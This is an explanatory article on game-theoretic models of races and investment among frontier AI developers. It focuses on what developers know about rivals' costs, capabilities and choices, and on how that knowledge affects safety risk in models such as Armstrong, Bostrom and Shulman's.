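# How AI developers come to know rivals' costs and capabilities in race and investment models

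## What a race or investment model says about information

Economists and AI researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to study competition between the companies and state projects that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. In a race model, these developers compete to be first or furthest ahead, often by giving up safety for speed. In an investment model, they choose how much to spend, mostly on compute (the chips and data-centre time that train and run AI models), and each developer's return depends on what its rivals spend. Both kinds of model need an assumption about what each developer knows about its rivals, and changing that assumption can reverse the prediction.

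Real developers face the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men would slow down if their competitors did, but neither can verify on his own that they would. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

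Spending decisions have the same difficulty. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) reported Amodei's warning that a developer can go bankrupt if its growth forecast is off by just a year. Amodei has also speculated about OpenAI's calculations, saying he isn't sure the company "has written down the spreadsheet" for its compute (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*).

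### Costs, capabilities and choices

A developer may not know what a rival pays for compute or how large a loss it could survive. This is an old problem in economics. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, used the example of two companies that compete on price without precise information about each other's costs or financial resources.

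A developer may also misjudge a rival's capability, or how far along the rival is. Race and investment models usually reduce capability to a single number, while in practice it is a set of measured abilities, only some of which can be seen in public releases. Outsiders cannot test AI models that a developer has built, and may be using itself, but has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes worries about such models inside both companies.

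A developer that knew a rival's costs and capability exactly might still not know the rival's choices, such as whether it is racing this month or has quietly stopped.

Game theorists classify this ignorance differently. A game has *complete information* when everyone's payoffs, including costs and capabilities, are common knowledge (defined below), and *incomplete information* otherwise. It has *imperfect information* when players do not see all the moves that others, or chance, have already made. Harsanyi warned against confusing the two. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because players know the rules and the stakes but cannot see each other's cards. An auction has incomplete information when bidders don't know what the painting is worth to one another, even if they see every bid.

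Costs fall on the incomplete side of this line and past choices on the imperfect side. Capability can fall on either, as the second paper by the same two economists makes clear. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each of two developers pick a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) at every moment. Developer *i*'s capability at time *t* is its starting capability plus all the speed it has put in since:

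$$A_{it} = A_{i0} + \int_0^t a_{is}\,ds$$

Through most of the paper, each developer knows its rival's starting point $A_{i0}$ and has observed all of the rival's past speeds, so it can work out the rival's capability. In a later variation, a developer cannot see its rival's internal capability until deployment, after a fixed lag. The lag makes information imperfect, though both developers still know the payoffs, and it makes restraint harder to sustain. Information would be incomplete if the developers were unsure of $A_{i0}$ or of how efficiently a rival turns compute into capability.

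Some models omit players' uncertainty about how far ahead or behind they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a one-shot game between two countries, lists that uncertainty among its future additions.

A developer can learn a rival's moves by watching it more closely, but it learns less about the rival's payoffs this way, because the same burst of spending could come from a rival with cheap compute or from a desperate one.

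### Strategies, best responses and Nash equilibrium

The *players* in these games are the developers. A *strategy* specifies what a player will do in every situation it might face, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected payoff, given the strategies the other players are using.

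A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, John Nash (1950) said that one list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point, his term for a Nash equilibrium, is a list that counters itself. He proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A game may have several, with quite different payoffs.

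In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between racing and pacing (holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances). Racing costs a low-cost developer 3 points less than it costs a high-cost one.

| Payoff to the developer choosing | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind, pacing | 6 | 0 |
| High-cost, racing | 4 | 2 |
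| Low-cost, racing | 7 | 5 |

Suppose both developers have high costs and this is common knowledge. If the rival paces, pacing is the best response (6 against 4), and if the rival races, racing is (2 against 0). The game therefore has three Nash equilibria, in which both pace, both race, or each paces with probability one half. This resembles the position Hassabis and Amodei described, in which each would slow down only if the other did. If both developers have low costs, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium has both racing for 5 points each, although both would have got 6 by pacing. A high-cost developer facing a low-cost one should also race, since its rival certainly will. A high-cost developer's best choice therefore depends on its rival's costs.

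### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if every member knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think no one else knows. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. The students already knew this, but each now learns that the others know it too and that they know she does, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

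In symbols, write $K(E)$ for the event that everyone knows $E$, and $K^n(E)$ for the result of applying $K$ to it $n$ times, so that $K^2(E)$ is the event that everyone knows that everyone knows $E$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), following a 1976 definition by the game theorist Robert Aumann, defines common knowledge of $E$ as

$$C(E) = E \cap \bigcap_{n=1}^{\infty} K^n(E)$$

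which is to say that $E$ is true and every one of the levels holds.

The levels of knowledge above the first matter to the two high-cost developers in the table. Suppose each has privately found out that the other's costs are high, so their costs are mutual knowledge, but the first developer doesn't know that the second has found out. The first may fear that the second still thinks its costs are low, expects it to race, and will race in response. If that fear is strong enough, the first developer races even though it knows its rival would rather pace. A credible public statement of both developers' accounts would remove the fear, even though neither would learn anything new about the other's costs.

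### Harsanyi's device: types and a shared prior

When payoffs are not common knowledge, Harsanyi wrote, a player's choice depends on what it expects the other player's payoffs to be (a first-order expectation), on what it thinks the other expects the first player's payoffs to be (a second-order expectation), and so on without end. He blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games until then.

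He solved this by adding a lottery before the game begins. In the price-competition example, the lottery has four chance events. Two determine the companies' costs and financial resources, one for each company, and the other two determine how much each company learns about its competitor. Both companies know the joint probabilities of all four events, but each sees only the outcomes that concern itself. The original game had incomplete information because the companies didn't know the payoffs. Adding the lottery turns it into a game of complete information, since both companies now know the rules, including the odds, and are missing only some of the lottery's outcomes. Their uncertainty about payoffs is now uncertainty about an earlier move in the game, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

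What the lottery deals a player is the player's *type*: its private characteristics, such as high or low cost, over which rivals hold probabilities. Harsanyi's types include a player's state of information as well as its costs, which is how the whole ladder of expectations fits inside the model. The probabilities governing the lottery are the *common prior*. After learning its own type $t_i$, a player works out the chance that its rival is of type $t_j$ by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

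$$p(t_j \mid t_i) = \frac{p(t_i, t_j)}{p(t_i)}$$

A player can infer something about its rival from its own type. If two developers buy chips from the same supplier, one that got them cheaply has some reason to think the other did too.

In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each type of player does the best it can given its beliefs about rivals' types and strategies. A strategy assigns an action to every type the player might have been. A high-cost developer needs to consider what a low-cost version of itself would have done, because its rival doesn't know which it faces and has to allow for both. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, published the following year, Harsanyi showed that every Nash equilibrium of the converted game corresponds to a Bayesian equilibrium of the original, and vice versa.

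Back to the table. Let each developer know only its own cost, and let each have high costs with probability $p$, independently of the other. Consider the plan "pace if high-cost, race if low-cost". A high-cost developer whose rival follows the plan meets pacing with probability $p$, so pacing is worth $6p$ to it and racing $4p + 2(1-p)$, or $2 + 2p$. Pacing is at least as good when $p$ is one half or more. A low-cost developer races in any case. So with $p = 0.7$ the plan is a Bayesian equilibrium, and with $p = 0.3$ it is not: two high-cost developers will then race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by pacing if they had known. (Racing by every type is an equilibrium at any $p$, as it was for two high-cost developers under complete information.)

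*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models two states competing for powerful AI. One of them privately knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. That preference is its type, and the two states share a prior probability over it.

Harsanyi's construction requires common knowledge of the prior instead of the payoffs. Suppose both developers in the example put $p$ at 0.9, but each believes the other puts it at 0.3. Each will then expect even a high-cost rival to race, and will race as well.

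It is disputed whether real players share a prior. The argument that they do is that people who seem to start from different beliefs must have had different information, which a fuller model would include. *Bayesian Games*, a set of university lecture notes, calls this a matter of faith, and adds that even if it were true at some level, nobody could write down or analyse the correct model. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi recommended assuming a common prior unless there were special reasons against it, and extended the theory to cases without one. Such reasons may well exist in AI. Developers who have read the same research still disagree about how dangerous advanced systems are, and secret data seems unlikely to explain all of that disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* conjectures that differing beliefs about the cost of unaligned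 superintelligence, and each side's access to the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

Modellers of Bayesian games also conventionally assume that every player chooses well given its beliefs. Amodei's remark about the spreadsheet expressed a different doubt, about whether a rival had done the calculation at all. Modellers can represent such a rival as one more type. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer assign some probability to its rival being a "crazy type" that never stops. Whether actual players would reach any of these equilibria also depends on what they know about one another's reasoning.

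### Models, experiments and the record

A model shows what follows from its assumptions and how much depends on each. In the same paper by Fudenberg and Koh, if each developer sees at once that the other has stopped, and both know each other to be rational, no equilibrium carries the technology past a certain threshold. If the news travels slowly enough and nothing else changes, there are equilibria in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. The mathematics cannot establish how fast such news travels between actual developers.

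Experiments test how players behave when the experimenter controls what they know. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), randomly paired participants played rival companies, choosing safe or unsafe development over at least five rounds. They were told that both players had the same instructions and saw the same information on their screens, which is about as close to common knowledge as a laboratory experiment can get. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models into a similar race, where an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but carries a private risk of losing its entire payoff at the end. Such studies can test whether players who know the payoffs act as the theory predicts, but they can't show what a developer knows, because participants are given facts that a developer would have to find out.

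The only evidence of how developers actually learn about their rivals comes from interviews, company documents, press reports and outside tests. In a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to results published by other companies, in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises steadily with the logarithm of training time. He said that Anthropic saw the same pattern across many more tasks. Anthropic was thus comparing its rivals' publications with its own private results. This kind of evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because developers choose what to publish and know that their rivals are reading.

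## Models in which every developer knows its rivals' position

Economists worked out much of the logic of AI race models in the 1970s and 1980s, when they studied companies competing for a patent. In these models, the first company to make the discovery takes the prize, and the others get little or nothing. Success usually depends partly on luck, but every company knows the odds, everyone's costs and the value of the prize. Information is therefore complete, even where companies can't see what their rivals are doing.

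### Spending for a chance of success

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave each of several identical companies a single decision: how much to spend on research, $x$, at the outset. The money buys a constant chance of discovery per unit of time, $h(x)$. With $h(x) = 0.1$ a year, a company that has not yet succeeded has roughly a 10% chance of doing so in the next twelve months. If $a$ is the rivals' combined chance per unit of time, $V$ the value of the prize and $r$ the rate at which companies discount future money, a company's expected profit is

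$$\Pi = \frac{V\,h(x)}{a + h(x) + r} - x$$

An extra rival raises $a$, which makes the company less likely to win but does not change its research costs. Loury found that each company then spends less, although the discovery comes sooner on average because more companies are looking for it.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in their own *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the way companies pay. Apart from a fixed cost $F$, each now pays $x$ per unit of time and stops as soon as anyone wins:

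$$\Pi = \frac{V\,h(x) - x}{a + h(x) + r} - F$$

In Lee and Wilde's model, a rival's success ends a company's spending as well as its chance of winning, and an extra rival makes each company spend more. An AI developer that rents compute and can cancel is closer to this model, while one that has already bought its chips is closer to Loury's. To predict how a developer will respond to a new competitor, its rivals would therefore need to know both how much it pays for compute and on what terms.

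In these two models, last year's research does not improve this year's chances, so no company can get ahead and rivals have no progress to observe. A company needs to know only $a$ about its rivals, and it can calculate $a$ because the companies are identical and know that they are.

In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let companies vary their research from moment to moment. She distinguished "information" (payoffs, odds and available strategies), which every company had, from "knowledge" (research findings), which each company kept to itself. A company's plan could respond to how much its rivals had learned, but not to what they had learned. In equilibrium, companies ignored their rivals' progress. Each followed a schedule that depended only on time, with research speeding up towards the date at which everyone would give up.

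This result depends on Reinganum's assumption that each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to bring success, so a rival's past research does not affect its future chances. She warned that the result would not hold under other assumptions about the odds. In her model, as in Lee and Wilde's, companies do more research when they have more rivals, at least if the winner takes everything. If imitators share the reward, more rivals can mean less research.

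### Why a small, visible lead can make the follower quit

When experience improves a company's chance of discovery, it matters who is ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyses two equally efficient companies, one of which starts slightly earlier. Each pays $c$ per unit of time to compete for a prize $V$. A company's chance of discovery per unit of time, $\mu$, grows with the time it has spent on research, so its expected profit at any moment, $\mu V - c$, is negative at first and positive later. The prize is large enough to cover one company's research through to the discovery, but not two companies' research. A company that stops cannot re-enter.

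The argument works backwards. Each company has a break-even point, the level of experience at which it would expect to cover its remaining costs even if its rival never left. If both stay in, the early starter reaches its break-even point first, and after that nothing will drive it out. The follower would still expect a loss from continuing, so it would then quit. Both companies can foresee this from the beginning. Anything the follower spent before then would only postpone its exit, so it quits at once and leaves the early starter alone in the market.

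A head start of a day would be enough to make the follower quit. The follower has no way of becoming the favourite, so it quits even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues called this *ε-preemption*, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The follower has to know that it is behind, and know the leader's costs well enough to be sure that the leader will break even first. The leader has to be confident that the follower knows this, or it may fear a long fight that neither can afford. The result also depends on ruling out empty threats. If companies could commit to continuing whatever happened, the follower might do so and force the leader out. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore considered only *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which every player's plan remains a best response at each later point in the game.

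In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar conclusion about two players racing to a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future and how efficiently each makes progress. A player needs to know these facts about its opponent to work out that it has already lost.

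A follower has a reason to stay in the race if luck can put it ahead. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, and a follower that happens to finish the first stage early becomes the leader. Everyone learns of the breakthrough immediately, and the former leader may quit. Harris and Vickers also included luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader works harder than the follower and effort rises as the gap closes. Laboratory evidence for these predictions is mixed. In an experiment also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, while Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found the greatest effort among tied players.

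A follower can also take risks on purpose. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) modeled competitors who choose between steady progress and a gamble. A follower that falls far enough behind quits, but before that it gambles, however poor the average return. For an AI developer, skipping safety tests might be such a gamble, and seeing exactly how far behind it is could prompt the developer to take it.

### How an information lag lets the follower catch up

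In Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, progress no longer depends on luck, and each of the two companies now learns what its rival did in a period only after that period ends. Each company must complete a fixed number of steps. In every period it can take no step at no cost, one step at cost $c_1$, or two steps at cost $c_2$, which is more than twice $c_1$. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

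Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3 (these numbers are invented). The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can take two, tie, and collect 5 on average at a cost of 3. If the leader takes two steps, the follower cannot win and should quit, but then the leader has paid 3 when 1 would have been enough. Each developer could exploit a predictable rival, so both randomise.

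Let $p$ be the probability that the leader takes one step, and $q$ the probability that the follower quits. The follower randomises only if sprinting is worth exactly as much as quitting, and the leader only if its two speeds are worth the same:

$$5p - 3 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10q + 5(1-q) - 1 = 10 - 3$$

Both $p$ and $q$ equal 0.6, so the follower sprints 40% of the time, and when it does, it draws level with probability 0.6. In a longer race it could then move ahead in the next period, which is what the economists meant by leapfrogging. A follower two or more steps behind cannot catch up within one period, so it quits and the leader continues at the cheap pace.

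Without the lag, the leader could watch for a sprint and match it. The follower would know that sprinting was useless and would not try, so the leader would keep its lead without the expense of sprinting. The lag removes this protection, and the leader must sometimes sprint against a rival that has already quit.

When Fudenberg and colleagues halved the period, the largest lead that a follower would contest fell from one step to half a step. As the information lag shrinks towards zero, so does that lead, and ε-preemption returns. The lead equals the distance a follower can make up at full effort before the leader finds out, so a given lag protects a follower more in fields where a burst of effort brings fast progress.

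In the lag model, a follower expects to earn nothing, however slightly it trails the leader. The economists thought this would no longer hold if discovery were uncertain enough and the lag long enough.

### Speed against safety

AI race models add a disaster that harms winners and losers alike. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but delays arrival.

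When the same total resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Above a critical number of developers, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the developer that achieves it, yet they still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a developer that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every developer more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on doom risk reverses at the critical number. With few developers, extra resources can make AGI safer.

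Fudenberg and Koh class this as a static model, in which developers decide once and cannot react to one another. Each uses the number of rivals and their resources to work out how best to divide its own. One result also requires rivals to be able to observe a developer's commitment to going slower, and to believe it. If they do, they slow down too, which can leave all the developers better off.

### Preemption when everyone shares the catastrophe

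Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes up the last stage of the race, when two developers are each able to deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. Deployment costs $I$ and is safe with probability $\pi$. A safe AGI is worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. An unsafe one costs each developer $D$. The leader's and follower's payoffs are

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

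The expected catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both and cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever $V$ exceeds

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

which does not contain $D$. For deployment to be worth more than nothing, $V$ must exceed a different threshold, which does:

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where developers deploy at an expected loss. With $I = 10$, $D = 100$, $\pi = 0.8$ and $S = 0$, the thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10, but the follower expects to lose 20. Doubling the size of the catastrophe leaves the first threshold unchanged and raises the second to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone from deploying. Sharing the prize narrows the region, and with the original numbers,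 guaranteeing the follower 40% would close it.

The cancellation is algebraically correct, but it compares going first with going second, and a developer faces that choice only if its rival is about to deploy. In the example, a developer that knew its rival was still years away would do better to wait until AGI was worth more than 37.5. Tan accepts this in a discussion outside the formal model, saying that reliable monitoring would let a leader ignore the threat of preemption while its rival was far behind. Near the finish, monitoring could instead increase the pressure to preempt, because a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system first.

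A developer's beliefs about its rival's safety also affect when it deploys. If it thinks its own deployment would be safe with probability $\pi_{self}$ and its rival's with a lower probability $\pi_{rival}$, it gains an extra $D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$ by going first. In the example, lowering $\pi_{rival}$ from 0.8 to 0.75 halves the threshold for deploying, from 12.5 to 6.25. In this case, a larger catastrophe makes developers deploy earlier. Two developers may each believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

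### A moratorium between two countries

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. The pause is temporary, so one of them still wins in the end. A country that wins after pausing is sure to be safe, and one that wins by racing is safe with probability 0.85, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. With $s_i$ for country $i$'s probability of a safe result if it wins (1 or 0.85), its expected payoff is

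$$P(i \text{ wins})\,[s_i - (1-s_i)C] + P(i \text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W) - (1-s_j)C]$$

A safe win is worth 1, $W$ is the winner's advantage over a safe loser, and $C$ is the cost of losing control, which both countries bear. If both choose the same policy, the country with the capability lead $\Delta$ wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build the technology. Racing while the other pauses is equivalent to 0.15 of extra lead.

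When the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and $\sigma$ is 0.1, racing is the only stable outcome for two exactly level countries if $C$ is below about 1.6. If $C$ is above about 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, it is stable for both countries to race or for both to pause, and which outcome occurs depends on trust.

At $C = 3$, level countries can sustain a pause, but not if one visibly leads by 0.2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races, because racing is worth 0.15 to it and pausing only 0.12. If neither knows which of them is ahead, and each thinks it equally likely that it leads or trails by 0.2, the pause is stable again, because when the other pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 on average and racing only 0.27. This agrees with a conjecture in the paper, based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that uncertainty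 about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases. A country that knew it was behind would still race.

### What the models take as known

| Model | Costs and payoffs | Capabilities | Rivals' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loury; Lee and Wilde | Known, identical | Nobody can get ahead | Made once, unseen |
| Reinganum | Known, identical | Amount learned known, findings private | Plans could respond to progress, but in equilibrium do not |
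| Harris and Vickers; *Racing with Uncertainty* | Known | Visible | Visible through progress |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, without a lag | Known, identical | Visible | Seen at once |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, with a lag | Known, identical | Known up to the last period | Seen one period late |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of rivals and their resources known | Chance of arriving first follows from speed | Made once, unseen |
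| Tan | Known, identical | Both known to be able to deploy | Deployment seen at once |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Known, including the cost of losing control | Exact gap known | Made once, unseen |

Modellers accept such assumptions partly because the alternatives are hard to solve. Even with identical companies, Reinganum had to assume mathematically convenient odds of success to calculate her equilibrium. If the companies' costs had been private, she would also have had to track each company's beliefs about the others and how every change in spending altered those beliefs. Models with complete information are also useful as benchmarks. Fudenberg and colleagues could identify the lag's effect because they knew what happened without it.

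The assumption that developers know their rivals' positions is sometimes fairly accurate. AI developers read each other's publications and can try each other's released models, so they have a reasonable idea of whose public models lead, but not of rivals' unreleased models or costs. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) dropped the assumption that competitors know each other's progress, and let them hold private information that changes at random as their research advances.

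Fudenberg and colleagues defended the assumption about costs only for equally efficient companies. If companies may differ in efficiency, they wrote, it is no longer reasonable to assume that each knows its rivals' payoffs. Companies might then start together and drop out one by one, the least efficient first, even if none had ever been ahead.

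## What happens to risk when developers learn each other's capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) solves the same race for developers who know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. It concludes that the danger increases as developers know more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race and finds that openness about capabilities is often safer than secrecy.

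### Capability minus safety

In the 2013 model, each of $n$ developers gets a random capability $c$, with every value from 0 to $\mu$ equally likely. Each developer then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is $c - s$, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every developer with nothing.

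A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and $1-e$ if a rival's does. Armstrong and colleagues called the loss $e$ *enmity*. At $e = 0$ a developer is indifferent to who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of $\mu$ determines how much a developer can improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds one point to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, that is enough to overtake any rival that keeps its own precautions, but if they range from 0 to 10, it seldom changes who wins.

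### When every developer can see the gap

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$, and the leader chooses safety $s_{top}$. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under $s_{top} - \Delta$, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it accepts second place, it gets $(1-e)s_{top}$. It therefore stays behind only if

$$(1-e)\,s_{top} \ge s_{top} - \Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s_{top} \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

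The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if the gap $\Delta$ is larger than $e$.

If two developers have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and enmity of 0.5, the capability gap is 0.3, so the leader chooses safety of 0.6. It wins and causes a disaster 40% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.3, which would also reduce its expected payoff below 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 for coming second, so it would overtake the leader.

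In equilibrium, the follower's safety is 0.3. This gives both developers a score of 0.6, with the tie going to the leader, and stops the leader from relaxing.

The risk of disaster here depends only on the gap between the two developers' capabilities, not on how capable they are overall. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader is completely safe. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%, and two equally capable developers take no precautions.

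### When developers know less

If none of the $n$ developers knows any developer's capability, even its own, they all choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability $1/n$. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption of ignorance was more plausible than it sounds, because in 2013 organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

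A developer in this position that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $es$ more to it than losing, which is the difference between $s$ and $(1-e)s$. But it has also made its AI more dangerous by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

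If each developer knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals', a strong developer takes more precautions than a weak one, because it will probably win in any case. The equilibrium is

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{1+e(n-1)}$$

In both formulas safety stops at 1. For two developers, averaging over all the capabilities they might have, the three cases give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | $\mu$ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
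|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when developers know no one's capability, including their own. Even learning only their own capability raises the risk, because strong developers then give up part of their advantage for more safety. That brings everyone's scores closer together, so a small cut in safety is more likely to change the winner.

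Learning a rival's capability can lead a developer to choose more safety or less. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 1. If the leader doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses safety of 0.5. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.9, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and if it learns that the rival's is 0.2, it raises its safety to 0.8. At full enmity, such cuts and increases are equally common, and they would cancel out exactly if safety had no ceiling. But a leader that is ahead by 1.5 can be no safer than one that is ahead by 1, while a near tie still pushes safety towards zero. Openness and secrecy are therefore equally risky in the third row, where no lead can exceed 1, and openness is riskier in the fourth.

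Armstrong and colleagues explained the difference by how often each kind of dangerous race occurs. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu$. When they are private, only weak developers take big risks, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that falls as $1/\mu^n$, which is much faster. With two developers and $\mu$ of at least $1+e$, the average risks are

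$$\text{private: } \frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2} \qquad\qquad \text{public: } \frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}$$

In this range, public information is more dangerous than secrecy when $\mu$ is greater than $\frac{(1+e)^2+e^2}{3e}$. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first square as a cube, which is inconsistent with the 2013 formulas.) When enmity is 0.5, this threshold is about 1.67. Below the threshold, public information is safer, as in the first row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in their text but not in their abstract, where they write simply that danger increases with how much developers know.

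Adding developers can make the race safer when each knows only its own capability, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability. It never does when developers know everyone's capability or nobody's. With enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ of 4, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0% if capabilities are private, but raises it from 12% to 27% if they are public.

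Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging developers to share what they know when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They added that secrecy can hinder trust and any agreement that depends on it.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a new technology, since research involves luck. They modelled two states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but a higher score $k = c - s$ now only improves the odds:

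$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

They called $m$ the *decisiveness* of the race. If $m$ is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time when $m$ is 6 and 88% of the time when $m$ is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's victory becomes certain and the 2013 model returns. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same curve, with $1/\sigma$ in place of $m$.)

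Luck makes the most difference between level rivals. Suppose two developers know that they are level and both choose safety $s$. A small cut $\varepsilon$ now raises a developer's chance of winning by only $m\varepsilon/4$, and winning is again worth $es$ more than losing. The cost is the extra danger $\varepsilon$ in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. These balance when

$$s = \frac{2}{me}$$

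or at 1 if that is lower. At full enmity, two level rivals take no precautions in the 2013 model. They choose safety of one third if $m$ is 6, and total safety if $m$ is 2 or less. Cutting corners is no longer worth the danger when it buys so little advantage.

Luck raises the risk of disaster when rivals know they are far apart, but by less than it lowers the risk when they are level. With enmity at 1, $m$ at 6 and one developer ahead by 0.63, the leader chooses safety of 0.67 and wins three times in four, while the follower chooses 0.22. The risk of disaster is 44%, compared with 37% in the 2013 model, where the reckless follower never wins. For level rivals, the risk is 67%, compared with 100% in the 2013 model.

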